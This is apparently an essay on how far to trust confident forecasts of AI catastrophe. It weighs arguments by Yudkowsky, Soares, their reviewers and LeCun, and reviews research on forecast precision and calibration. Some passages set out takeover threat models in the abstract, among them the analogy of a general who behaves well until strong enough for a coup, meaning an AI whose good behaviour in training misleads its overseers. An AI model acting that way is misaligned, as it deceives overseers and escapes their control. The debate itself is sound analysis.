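How far trust should fall depends on how much more often careless speakers make near-certain statements than careful ones do. If the ratio is two to one, a listener who was 70 per cent sure that a speaker was careful should now be 54 per cent sure. Nobody has measured that ratio for commentators on AI, but a listener can ask the speaker how likely the argument is to be wrong, and what the chance of catastrophe would be if it were. A speaker who answers "one in ten, and then 50 per cent" has lowered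 their own estimate from 99.9 per cent to about 95, and the listener has little reason left to trust them less.

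## The case that near-certainty can be earned

The people best known for near-certainty about AI would not accept the figures "one in ten, and then 50 per cent". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think their argument is very unlikely to be wrong, and that disaster would still be likely if one part of it failed. Yann LeCun thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect disaster.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a conditional claim. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the longer version, which covers any group anywhere that builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building one. According to *More Was Possible*, a review of the book by the magazine editor Clara Collier, their proposal would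 make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

A p(doom) usually isn't conditional on superintelligence being built. Someone who gives extinction a 98 per cent chance if superintelligence is built, and a 50 per cent chance that a treaty stops anyone from building it, has a p(doom) of 49 per cent from this cause. So the book's confidence isn't directly comparable with Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent". But Soares has also given an unconditional figure of more than 90 per cent within the lifetimes of people now alive. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's announcement on April Fool's Day 2022 that the new strategy of their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was "death with dignity", because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the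 problem.

### Knowing the result without the route

The argument for near-certainty is that someone can expect a superintelligence to kill people without claiming to know how, because an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it isn't. Anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur, though nobody can say which moves it will make. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can trace its molecules.

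The chess example is a good answer to people who won't take the danger seriously until someone describes how a superintelligence would kill them. But confidence about chess is based on measurement. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent, and the ratings come from large numbers of games. A chess program is also certain to be playing to win. So the example supports the claim that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether there would be one.

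The authors' argument for that is more like the ice cube example. Water molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways as a liquid than as ice. Likewise, they think an AI could end up with a vast range of goals, and that very few of those would be best served by a world full of thriving people. In a passage Collier quotes, they compare this to the way people have nothing against prime numbers but never bother to make the number of stones in a house prime.

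Ice melts because its molecules move at random, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing and then discourage behaviour they dislike. Collier adds that when chatbots have harmed their users, the motive has been a familiar one, since flattery keeps people using the product. Rob Bensinger, in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers for MIRI's side that training produces a mess of drives that happen to give good results during training. The same drives can produce different results once the system is powerful enough to have new options. Both descriptions fit the chatbots people use today. The likelihood of Bensinger's outcome depends on how well training works, which we can't determine by counting possible goals.

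### Many ways to fail

Soares thinks survival would take an improbable chain of events, though he says people often take him to be predicting such a chain himself. Researchers would have to solve a hard technical problem, the team that builds the system would have to act sensibly, and countries would have to coordinate well enough to give them time. He allows that a very good technical solution might make up for bad coordination, but he thinks several things must go right together.

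This reverses the multiple-stage argument, which Soares has criticised others for using. He admits that his stages are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve the others. So adding stages to his list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

Treating correlated problems as independent can greatly understate the chance of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity must solve six problems to survive. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is competent, in which case it solves each problem with 95 per cent probability. Otherwise it solves each with 20 per cent probability. Each problem then has about a 24 per cent chance of being solved overall, and multiplying six of those chances together gives a survival chance of 0.02 per cent. The correct figure is 3.7 per cent, about 200 times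 higher, and nearly all of it comes from the competent case. Adding ten more problems only lowers it to 2.2 per cent. With six problems, however, raising the chance of competence from 5 to 30 per cent lifts survival to 22 per cent.

So this kind of near-certainty comes mostly from one judgement about people, and the length of the list adds little. Soares supports his judgement with the US government's response to Covid, which included banning private tests. That is fair evidence, but governments have also done better, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

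MIRI makes a stronger many-routes argument for a narrower claim, which concerns what an AI could do and not what it would want. Some readers had complained that Soares takes it as given that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that an AI able to do science would have over people. It could think faster and use more hardware, and engineers could optimise it for mathematics, which evolution never did for humans. Any one of these advantages might be enough to defeat humanity. If there were five, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of being enough, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one was. They probably aren't fully independent, but the argument doesn't depend on many things all going wrong.

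An optimist can use the same structure. The reviewer mentioned earlier, who gives misaligned AI a 2.6 per cent chance of killing or disempowering everyone, lists five safeguards that could each prevent it. The reviewer gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier safeguards have failed.

| Safeguard | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
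| Researchers find better methods | 70% |
| A near miss persuades people to shut the systems down | 60% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. Even if each safeguard had a 90 per cent chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe would be only 59 per cent. For it to reach 99 per cent, each safeguard would need a 99.8 per cent chance of failing. Soares holds that avoiding catastrophe requires several things to go right, while the reviewer holds that it requires only one, so they can agree about how hard each problem is and still give probabilities at opposite ends of the scale. They have to argue about whether a single success would be enough.

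### How much evidence is enough?

Mark Xu's example of hearing a stranger's name is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that 99 per cent is too high for any human belief. By Xu's estimate, hearing the name raises the odds that it is the stranger's by a factor of 20 million. That is about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. He gives other everyday examples, such as reading the name of a country's capital on Wikipedia or hearing someone mention that they can juggle. Going from even odds to 99 per cent takes fewer than seven bits. Someone who starts by giving AI doom a one in a million chance would need about 27 bits to reach 99 per cent, only slightly more than the name provides.

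Independent bits of evidence are hard to get. A listener who hears Xu give his name to a second person learns very little, because if he lied the first time he would probably lie again. The listener needs another kind of evidence, such as the driving licence, to get much beyond odds of 20 to 1. Similarly, someone who reads twenty essays on AI doom that share a premise about how AI systems acquire goals gets little more evidence than someone who reads one.

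The book's defenders say that the authors' pessimism comes from searching for a solution for many years without finding one. This is a different kind of evidence, but it may not be strong. Suppose a small group would have had a 50 per cent chance of failing by now even if the problem were solvable in time, and was certain to fail if it weren't. Failure then favours the pessimistic view by two to one, which is one bit of evidence. For a reader who thinks MIRI would almost certainly have found any solution that existed, the failure is much stronger evidence.

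### Yudkowsky on modesty

Yudkowsky has long argued that lowering one's confidence isn't a virtue in itself. In *The Proper Use of Humility*, an essay from 2006, he describes an engineer who builds in a fail-safe and a student who checks the answers to a maths test. Both are humble because they expect to make mistakes and guard against them. Another student says that no amount of checking can make an answer certain, and so doesn't check. The essay also describes a creationist who tells biologists to be humble about evolution but applies this doubt only to that theory.

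By this standard, a commentator who cuts 99 per cent to 90 to sound reasonable hasn't become more careful. That is right, and it is consistent with the previous section's allowance for error, which corrects for a particular kind of mistake. But the standard also applies to Yudkowsky. A forecaster's fail-safe would be to say in advance what evidence would change the forecast.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) challenges the idea that people should defer to experts. He had concluded from reading economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and doing great damage. If he had deferred to the bank's professionals, he would have assumed that they knew better. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and he thinks the results showed that he had been right. He argues that the bankers' agreement was weak evidence because they did not suffer personally for being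 wrong.

People at AI companies have obvious reasons to believe that their work is safe, so this kind of reasoning suits Yudkowsky's case. But he picked the Japanese example himself, and in it he was siding with some economists against others. It also gives him no reason to discount well-informed people outside the companies, including several who reviewed the book, who worry about AI but give much lower figures.

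### What reviewers objected to

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, objected mainly to the certainty, although he also found the arguments weaker than he had expected. In his reply to Bensinger, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and puts his own estimate at 1 to 10 per cent. He asks how anyone can be so confident that everything researchers might do with the help of AI systems will not be enough. He also worries about the effect of the message. He says a potential donor who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety lost interest after coming to think that "AI safety" meant stopping AI altogether.

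Bensinger badly misread MacAskill's short review, which called the risk of takeover "enormously important". He thought the phrase could be a polite way of describing a chance of one in 10,000, and he wrote a long reply that assumed MacAskill was much less worried than he is. If MacAskill had written "I think 1 to 10 per cent", he would have prevented the misunderstanding. Bensinger later apologised in case he had got MacAskill's view wrong.

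Collier rejects both the argument and the certainty. She takes superintelligent AI seriously, but thinks the book depends on a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, and barely defends the idea. If progress is gradual, she argues, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials are the book's) called her review disappointing. Collier conceded in a comment there that she had overstated the required jump, but still thinks the book needs a radical break between the first human-level systems and earlier ones.

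Bensinger's best argument on this point is an analogy to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup, and the general's good behaviour until then is a poor guide to what happens next. Smooth technical progress therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change in an AI's situation. This is a strong reason to doubt safety tests on weaker systems, but it doesn't justify being 99 per cent sure of a coup, because generals who passed up smaller chances to misbehave are probably more loyal than average.

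The evidence on takeoff has shifted towards Yudkowsky's view. Paul Christiano, who did most to popularise the idea of gradual progress, gave a sudden takeoff a 30 per cent chance in 2018. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might go to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. He lost the bet, which is a success for Yudkowsky against a well-informed opponent.

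Others liked the book but didn't share its confidence. Collier reports that Scott Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommended it to general readers, though both were much less certain of its main premise. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence. He told Bensinger that the authors chose to build the book around a claim much stronger than their main recommendations required.

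The mathematician Timothy Gowers read it in a day in autumn 2026 and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. Gowers sorts arguments about AI into successive layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main objection then was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now puts his arguments from that time in the first layer, but writes that he is still far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

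That seems a reasonable response to a short book on a disputed subject. Some critics wanted the introduction to warn readers that the evidence behind the authors' near-certainty wouldn't fit in the book. A defender replied that the title is a claim about the world, not a request that readers adopt any particular probability. Those are different, but few people will take "everyone dies" to be a claim the authors are 70 per cent sure of.

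### LeCun's grounds for near-zero

LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is, a much stronger claim than his "below 0.01%". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, which is a hundred times lower than 0.01%. LeCun's comparison wrongly suggests that the AI figure is as well supported as the asteroid figure, which is backed by astronomers' observations.

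LeCun is optimistic mainly because people design machines and fix them as they go. He compares AI with jet engines. Nobody could have made a jet engine safe before it existed, and engineers made them extremely reliable through years of testing and repair. He expects AI to develop in the same way, with designers choosing the objectives and adding limits. He also doesn't think intelligence brings a desire to dominate, so in his view an AI would have that desire only if somebody built it in.

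The jet engine comparison describes well how most technologies became safe. Engineers learned a great deal about aircraft from crashes, for example. But the comparison assumes that people survive the failures and notice them, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. LeCun's figure of 0.01 per cent also requires very high confidence. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence, his figure allows at most a one in 5,000 chance that correction then fails fatally. Someone could find the comparison convincing and still not be that sure it applies to a new kind of machine.

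LeCun also argues that a scenario without evidence deserves no appreciable probability, and that people who propose one can't ask others to disprove it. Bertrand Russell made the same point about a china teapot orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars, which nobody should believe in just because nobody can prove it isn't there. The AI scenario differs from the teapot because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and Bensinger quotes OpenAI's admission in 2023 that it had no solution for controlling one. That still falls well short of evidence that everyone will die.

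### Who has to prove what?

Sceptics sometimes argue that predicting a specific event takes more evidence than denying it will happen, because most specific events don't happen. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that superintelligence has at least a 1 per cent chance of arriving within five years. A critic replies that the chance for any given decade should start far below 1 per cent and rise only with evidence. The critic sees almost no such evidence, arguing that current language models can't learn and plan as a general intelligence would have to.

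The starting point is a poor one for a decade in which companies are spending heavily to build such systems and making progress, though it would be fair for a decade picked at random from history. Christiano lost a bet about this kind of progress, in mathematics. Someone who gave superintelligence a tiny chance because they thought the technology was not advancing should now give it a larger one, although skill at mathematics is no evidence that people would lose control.

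The asymmetry mostly disappears once the question is what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. The claim that people will permanently keep control of something far more capable than themselves is as specific as the claim that they will lose it. Soares treats keeping control as the narrow target, LeCun treats losing it as the narrow target, and each asks the other side for proof. A commenter on Bensinger's post similarly reversed MacAskill's question about how anyone could be so sure that safety work would be insufficient, asking how anyone could be so sure that it would be sufficient.

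A weaker or narrower denial needs much less support. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but accepts that AI carries many real risks. Even someone who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance over fifty years, spread evenly, could agree with him, because they would put the chance by 2030 below 1 per cent. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) summarises Pinker's claim as being that AI "might not be so dangerous after all", which is compatible with almost any p(doom) short of certainty.

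The case for slowing down doesn't require near-certainty. Bensinger argued that the optimistic plan depends on five disputed claims, and that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all five. He considered the remaining 10 per cent reason enough to slow down, since nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that the book did not argue for "10% chance of ruin". Bensinger later wrote that MIRI cared far more about agreement on measures such as monitoring AI chips than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or much higher.

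## Whether finer-grained forecasts are more accurate

MIRI may be content to leave open whether the risk is 20 or 50 per cent, but anyone who states such a figure needs to be able to tell the two apart. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, doubted that analysts can make finer distinctions than that about ordinary political events. He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and thought that an analyst who offers such numbers is relying on gut feeling again.

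Friedman and colleagues tested this in the study of Good Judgment Project forecasts mentioned earlier. The 888,328 forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions and came from 1,832 volunteers, each of whom made at least 25 predictions in a year. The tournament's sponsor chose the questions for their importance to foreign policy, whether or not they suited statistical methods. One was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

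If the finer distinctions reflect only the forecaster's conviction, rounding them away should not reduce accuracy. Rounding might even improve accuracy, because forecasters tend to be overconfident and it moves their most extreme forecasts towards the middle.

### Rounding the forecasts and scoring them again

Friedman and colleagues computed Brier scores for the original forecasts, then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider category (a "bin") and computed the scores again. They chose bins to match the ways intelligence analysts express doubt. Two bins represent the phrase "we judge", which conveys only that something is probably true, and three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence.

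The official 2015 scale has seven terms, which cover ranges of unequal width. In *Returns to Precision*, Mellers lists the first four as "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent), "very unlikely" (5 to 20), "unlikely" (20 to 45) and "roughly even odds" (45 to 55). The top three ranges mirror the bottom three. Another official scale has seven equal ranges.

The table shows what each scale does to a single forecast of 90 per cent. The last column gives the average score if such forecasts come true nine times in ten.

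| Scale | 90% becomes | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.0900 |
| Official scale of 2015 | 87.5% | 0.016 | 0.766 | 0.0906 |
| Seven equal bins | 92.9% | 0.005 | 0.862 | 0.0908 |
| Three bins | 83.3% | 0.028 | 0.694 | 0.0944 |
| Two bins | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.1125 |

Rounding a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities worsens the score, on average, by the square of the distance the forecast moves. A move of 2.5 percentage points worsens it by 0.0006, and a move of 15 points worsens it by 0.0225, or 36 times as much. Rounding can improve the score of an overconfident forecaster. If events that a forecaster calls 90 per cent likely happen only 80 per cent of the time, rounding the forecast to the three-bin figure of 83.3 per cent brings it closer to the actual frequency.

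Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so Friedman and colleagues didn't count them as separate pieces of evidence. They averaged the scores on each question first, which left 380 data points. These are the average increases in the Brier score after rounding, with the median question in brackets:

| Scale | Everyone | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in teams | Superforecasters |
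|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding (Brier score) | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Official scale of 2015 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

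Lowenthal was wrong about these forecasters. Even untrained people working alone made distinctions that would have been lost if their forecasts were rounded into two or three categories, and this rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most.

The largest percentages are less dramatic than they look because they are calculated from very small scores. If every superforecaster gave 2 per cent to something that didn't happen, the group's score on that question was 0.0004. Rounding to two bins turns 2 per cent into 25 and raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high, even though 25 per cent is still on the right side of 50. A few questions like this can raise the average a lot.

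The official scale of 2015, by contrast, reduced accuracy very little. It raised a score of 0.153 by 0.7 per cent, or about 0.001, which is how much a well-calibrated forecaster's score would worsen if every forecast moved about three percentage points. But this assumes that the reader knows the scale and takes each term at its midpoint. In Budescu's experiment, the typical volunteer who saw "very unlikely" without any numbers took it to mean 33 per cent. If a forecaster means 10 per cent, rounding it to the official midpoint of 12.5 worsens the score by 0.0006 on average, while reading it as 33 worsens the score by 0.053, more than 80 times as much. So for most forecasters, the main benefit of giving a number is probably that it prevents misunderstanding. A commentator who says "about 10 per cent" gets nearly all of that benefit without claiming to know whether the figure is 9 or 11.

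### Near 0 and 100 per cent

Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the official 2015 scale made them 6.1 per cent less accurate, while rounding them to seven equal bins made them 40.4 per cent less accurate. Both scales have seven categories, but the official scale has narrow ones at each end. The lowest equal bin runs from 0 to 14 per cent, so a forecast of 1 per cent becomes 7 per cent.

Friedman and colleagues also rounded the forecasts in each of the seven equal bins separately. In the lowest and highest bins, rounding raised superforecasters' Brier scores by 86 per cent on average and by 32 per cent on the median question. In the middle bin it raised them by less than 2 per cent.

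For forecasters as a whole, rounding extreme forecasts had mixed results. It made the Brier score 3.4 per cent worse on average but 0.5 per cent better on the median question. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more, rounding improved the average by 1.1 per cent and the median by 7.5 per cent. Before calculating the logarithmic scores, Friedman and colleagues changed every forecast of 0 or 100 per cent (19 per cent of the data) to 1 or 99 per cent to avoid infinite penalties.

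The likely reason is overconfidence. Changing a forecast from 1 to 7 per cent improves the expected Brier score if events forecast at 1 per cent happen more than about 4 per cent of the time, and the expected logarithmic score if they happen more than about 3 per cent of the time, so a forecaster doesn't have to be wrong very often for the change to help. On questions like these, a listener should take "1 per cent" literally from a superforecaster, but would do about as well treating it as "7 per cent" from most other people.

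Extreme forecasts weren't a bad sign in themselves, however. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) examined 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. Those whose first forecasts on a question were closer to 0 or 100 per cent tended to be slightly more accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.15. They were better at discrimination, and their calibration was hardly any worse. They knew that the organisers would score every forecast within months, so they had a reason to make extreme forecasts only when they had grounds for them.

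### How many distinctions a forecaster can make

Friedman and colleagues measured how fine a scale each person could use by rounding that person's forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on until the typical loss of accuracy was too small to detect. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. The study's simplest statistical model implies between three and four bins for an otherwise average forecaster. When they grouped forecasts by question instead of by person, the average was 6.1 bins, and 42 per cent of questions needed more than seven.

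These figures probably understate what people can do, because a loss too small to detect may still be real. Someone torn between 10 and 15 per cent who leans towards 10 might say 12, and rounding discards the lean. It is more plausible that each estimate has some error, which shrinks as the forecaster gets better, than that people can distinguish only a fixed number of probability levels.

Friedman and colleagues then looked for traits and habits associated with needing more bins. The table shows the effect of each one with the others held constant. For everything except training and teamwork, this is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a measure of how much people typically differ.

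| Trait or habit | Change in number of bins |
|---|---|
| Better Brier score | +1.6 |
| More questions answered | +1.2 |
| An hour of training in probability | +0.7 |
| Working in a team | +0.4 |
| More revisions per question | +0.3 |
| More forecasts that aren't multiples of ten | −0.2 (not statistically significant) |

The organisers had assigned training and teamwork at random, so those two probably caused the improvement. Training covered topics such as using base rates and avoiding common biases. The effect of answering more questions is harder to interpret, because practice may help, but having more forecasts from a person also makes small losses easier to detect. Education, numeracy and scores on several tests of reasoning and thinking style made no significant difference once Friedman and colleagues allowed for accuracy.

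The last row matters most to a listener. Friedman and colleagues expected rounding to reduce accuracy more for forecasters who avoided round numbers, because their digits would contain more information, but they found no sign of this. Among equally accurate forecasters, someone who says "43 per cent" is no more likely to be making a real distinction than someone who says "40".

### Round numbers as a clue to skill

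Other results from the same project seem to contradict this. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that forecasters who used multiples of five were more accurate on average than those who stuck to multiples of ten, and that those who used single percentage points were more accurate still.

Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Tetlock and Gardner compared all forecasters and found that those who used single percentage points were generally more accurate. Perhaps they were more careful, and someone who takes the trouble to choose between 41% and 43% may also take the trouble to read the news and revise their forecasts. Friedman and colleagues compared forecasters with similar Brier scores and found that those who used finer numbers did not lose more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded.

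The two sets of results also agree fairly well on how fine a scale people can use. Tetlock and Gardner write that rounding superforecasters' estimates even to the nearest five points made them less accurate. In a 2015 journal article, Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly with rounding to the nearest ten points, and everyone else's only with rounding to the nearest 33. These results are close to the 11 bins and the three or four bins in the later study, so the five-point claim may be a little strong.

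A listener who knows nothing else about a forecaster could therefore treat unrounded numbers as a weak sign of skill, but only if the forecaster has no reason to fake them. In the tournament, nobody gained anything by looking precise. An Econlib review of the book (2015) warned that the finding "could easily reverse if widely known", and one reader predicted that people who make up forecasts would start quoting three decimal places to sound credible. Someone who publishes a p(doom) may well want to sound credible, and adding digits is easy. Extra digits can also appear when nobody is trying to impress, as in the Effective Altruism Forum essay that reached 17.42 per cent by multiplying and averaging rough guesses.

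There are better clues to a forecaster's accuracy than how fine-grained their forecasts are. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied two later tournaments, one with volunteers and one with paid online workers. Before any questions had resolved, tests of intelligence and thinking style gave some indication of who would forecast well. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance was a better guide in both groups, and its advantage kept growing.

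Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many such clues on one dataset. The table shows how strongly each was related to a forecaster's accuracy on a separate set of questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Clue | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on earlier or other questions | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Small revisions instead of large ones | 0.45 |
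| Frequent revisions | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| An advanced degree | 0.01 |
| The forecaster's own rating of their expertise | 0.00 |

Only the first of these requires questions to have resolved. Closeness to the crowd is of little use for judging forecasts of AI extinction, because well-informed people disagree so widely that a forecaster could be close to one crowd and far from another. This measure also penalises anyone who is right when most people are wrong. Revisions are easier to use, because if a commentator publishes a p(doom) regularly, a listener can see whether it moves in small steps as news arrives or jumps from 10 to 60 per cent and back.

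A listener could also ask the commentator to take a short forecasting test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that one that Mark Himmelstein and others developed for the Forecasting Research Institute predicts more than 60 per cent of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere.

### Measuring precision in log-odds

Counting bins of equal width treats the gap between 50 and 55 per cent as the same size as the gap between 0.01 and 5 per cent. This is a poor way to measure the precision of p(doom) estimates, since many disagreements are near the ends of the scale. An alternative is to measure it in log-odds.

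The log-odds of an event are the base-2 logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and are measured in bits, as evidence is. A probability of 50 per cent is 0 bits, 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) is 2 bits and 20 per cent is −2 bits.

| Pair of estimates | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% and 10% | 9.99 | 10.1 |
| 99% and 99.999999% | just under 1 | 19.9 |

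Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 per cent is about as far from 10 per cent in percentage points as 40 is from 50. In log-odds, measured in bits, it is about 17 times as far, which fits the size of the disagreement much better. Log-odds also help to separate precision from near-certainty. Rounding 54.99999 to 55 per cent changes almost nothing on either measure, but rounding 99.99999 to 100 per cent is a tiny step in percentage points and an infinite one in bits, because it leaves no chance of being wrong.

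To measure a forecaster's precision this way, a tester would convert a set of resolved forecasts to log-odds, round them or add random noise, convert them back to probabilities, and see how large the change must be to make the score clearly worse. Noise has an advantage in small samples because the tester can repeat the process many times and average the results. Rounding can improve a score by luck in such samples, for example by moving a forecast from 75 per cent to 77 for an event that happened.

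The answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent. This mistake raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008. Saying 50 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent raises it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the second mistake is only three times the penalty for the first. So a test of precision based on the Brier score can barely detect whether someone can tell a one in a thousand risk from a one in a hundred risk, even though a government might treat the two very differently.

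Friedman and colleagues' data can't settle that question either, because their finest scale was whole percentages and the lowest term on the official scale starts at 1 per cent. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI and LeCun's 0.01 per cent are both below 1 per cent.

### What the tournament couldn't test

The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy, last-minute forecasts explained their results. They set aside 109,240 forecasts that were within five points of 0 or 100 per cent and less than two weeks from the deadline, and divided the rest into three groups by time remaining. Precision improved accuracy in every group. The region and topic of a question made little difference. This is good evidence that the finding holds across international politics over a few months,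 but the project had no questions that took many years to resolve, whereas Evan Hubinger's forecast covers ten years.

Every question also had to be clear enough for the organisers to judge afterwards whether the event had happened. Most p(doom) statements are too vague to meet that requirement.

The project did not compare words with numbers directly, either. All the forecasters gave percentages, which Friedman and colleagues later rounded to fit verbal scales. Forecasters asked to answer in words might have thought about the questions differently, for better or worse. Friedman and colleagues considered a randomised comparison impractical, because nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether the analyst meant 70 or 90 per cent. They also argue that analysts already have to decide roughly where a judgement falls on the number line before choosing an official term.

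The volunteers weren't typical of foreign policy analysts, let alone people who write about AI. Their average age was 40, 83 per cent were men, and they had chosen to forecast in their spare time. But education and numeracy did not predict who could use a finer scale, so a commentator's lack of mathematical training is a poor reason to dismiss their probability estimate.

The lack of a formula behind a p(doom) doesn't show that its digits are meaningless, though this is a common objection to forecasts of AI extinction. The forecasters in the study predicted complicated and mostly one-off events, often without a formal model, and their numbers still contained more information than a few verbal categories could hold. But the study doesn't show that the digits of a p(doom) are informative. Friedman and colleagues could detect information in people's digits only because they had many forecasts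 from each person and knew the outcomes, whereas a p(doom) is a single forecast with no known outcome.

A commentator who also forecasts AI milestones could provide enough forecasts for the same test. A good result would not show whether the skill extends to predicting extinction. But if events that the commentator calls 60 per cent likely happen as often as those they call 80 per cent likely, listeners have little reason to care whether the same person's p(doom) is 12 or 17 per cent.

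## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams. In a fourth stage, they read another team's reasoning. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

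The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing this by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent, according to Hadshar's summary of the AI results, produced with the institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in months of debate.

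Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls being on a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

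Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that the danger will come from systems not yet built.

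The experts' 3 per cent estimate isn't the view of AI researchers in general. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed less about what to do than you might expect from their forecasts. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes.

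### Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other

The organisers could score the short-range forecasts after a few years, but not those for 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most closely earned the best scores.

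The method assumes that the other participants are well informed and trying to be accurate. If they are, their answers should fall near the truth, so a participant's best estimate of the truth is also a good prediction of those answers. The method gives participants a reason to study the arguments carefully, and there is some evidence that people who do well at it also make better short-range forecasts.

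Scoring participants on how well they predict the group's answer fails when the group shares a bias. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 5 per cent and one participant has worked this out, but also knows that most of the others distrust theoretical arguments and will say about 0.4 per cent. That participant gets the best score by predicting 0.4 per cent, and gets no credit for knowing that the others are wrong.

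The people who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk, as these medians show.

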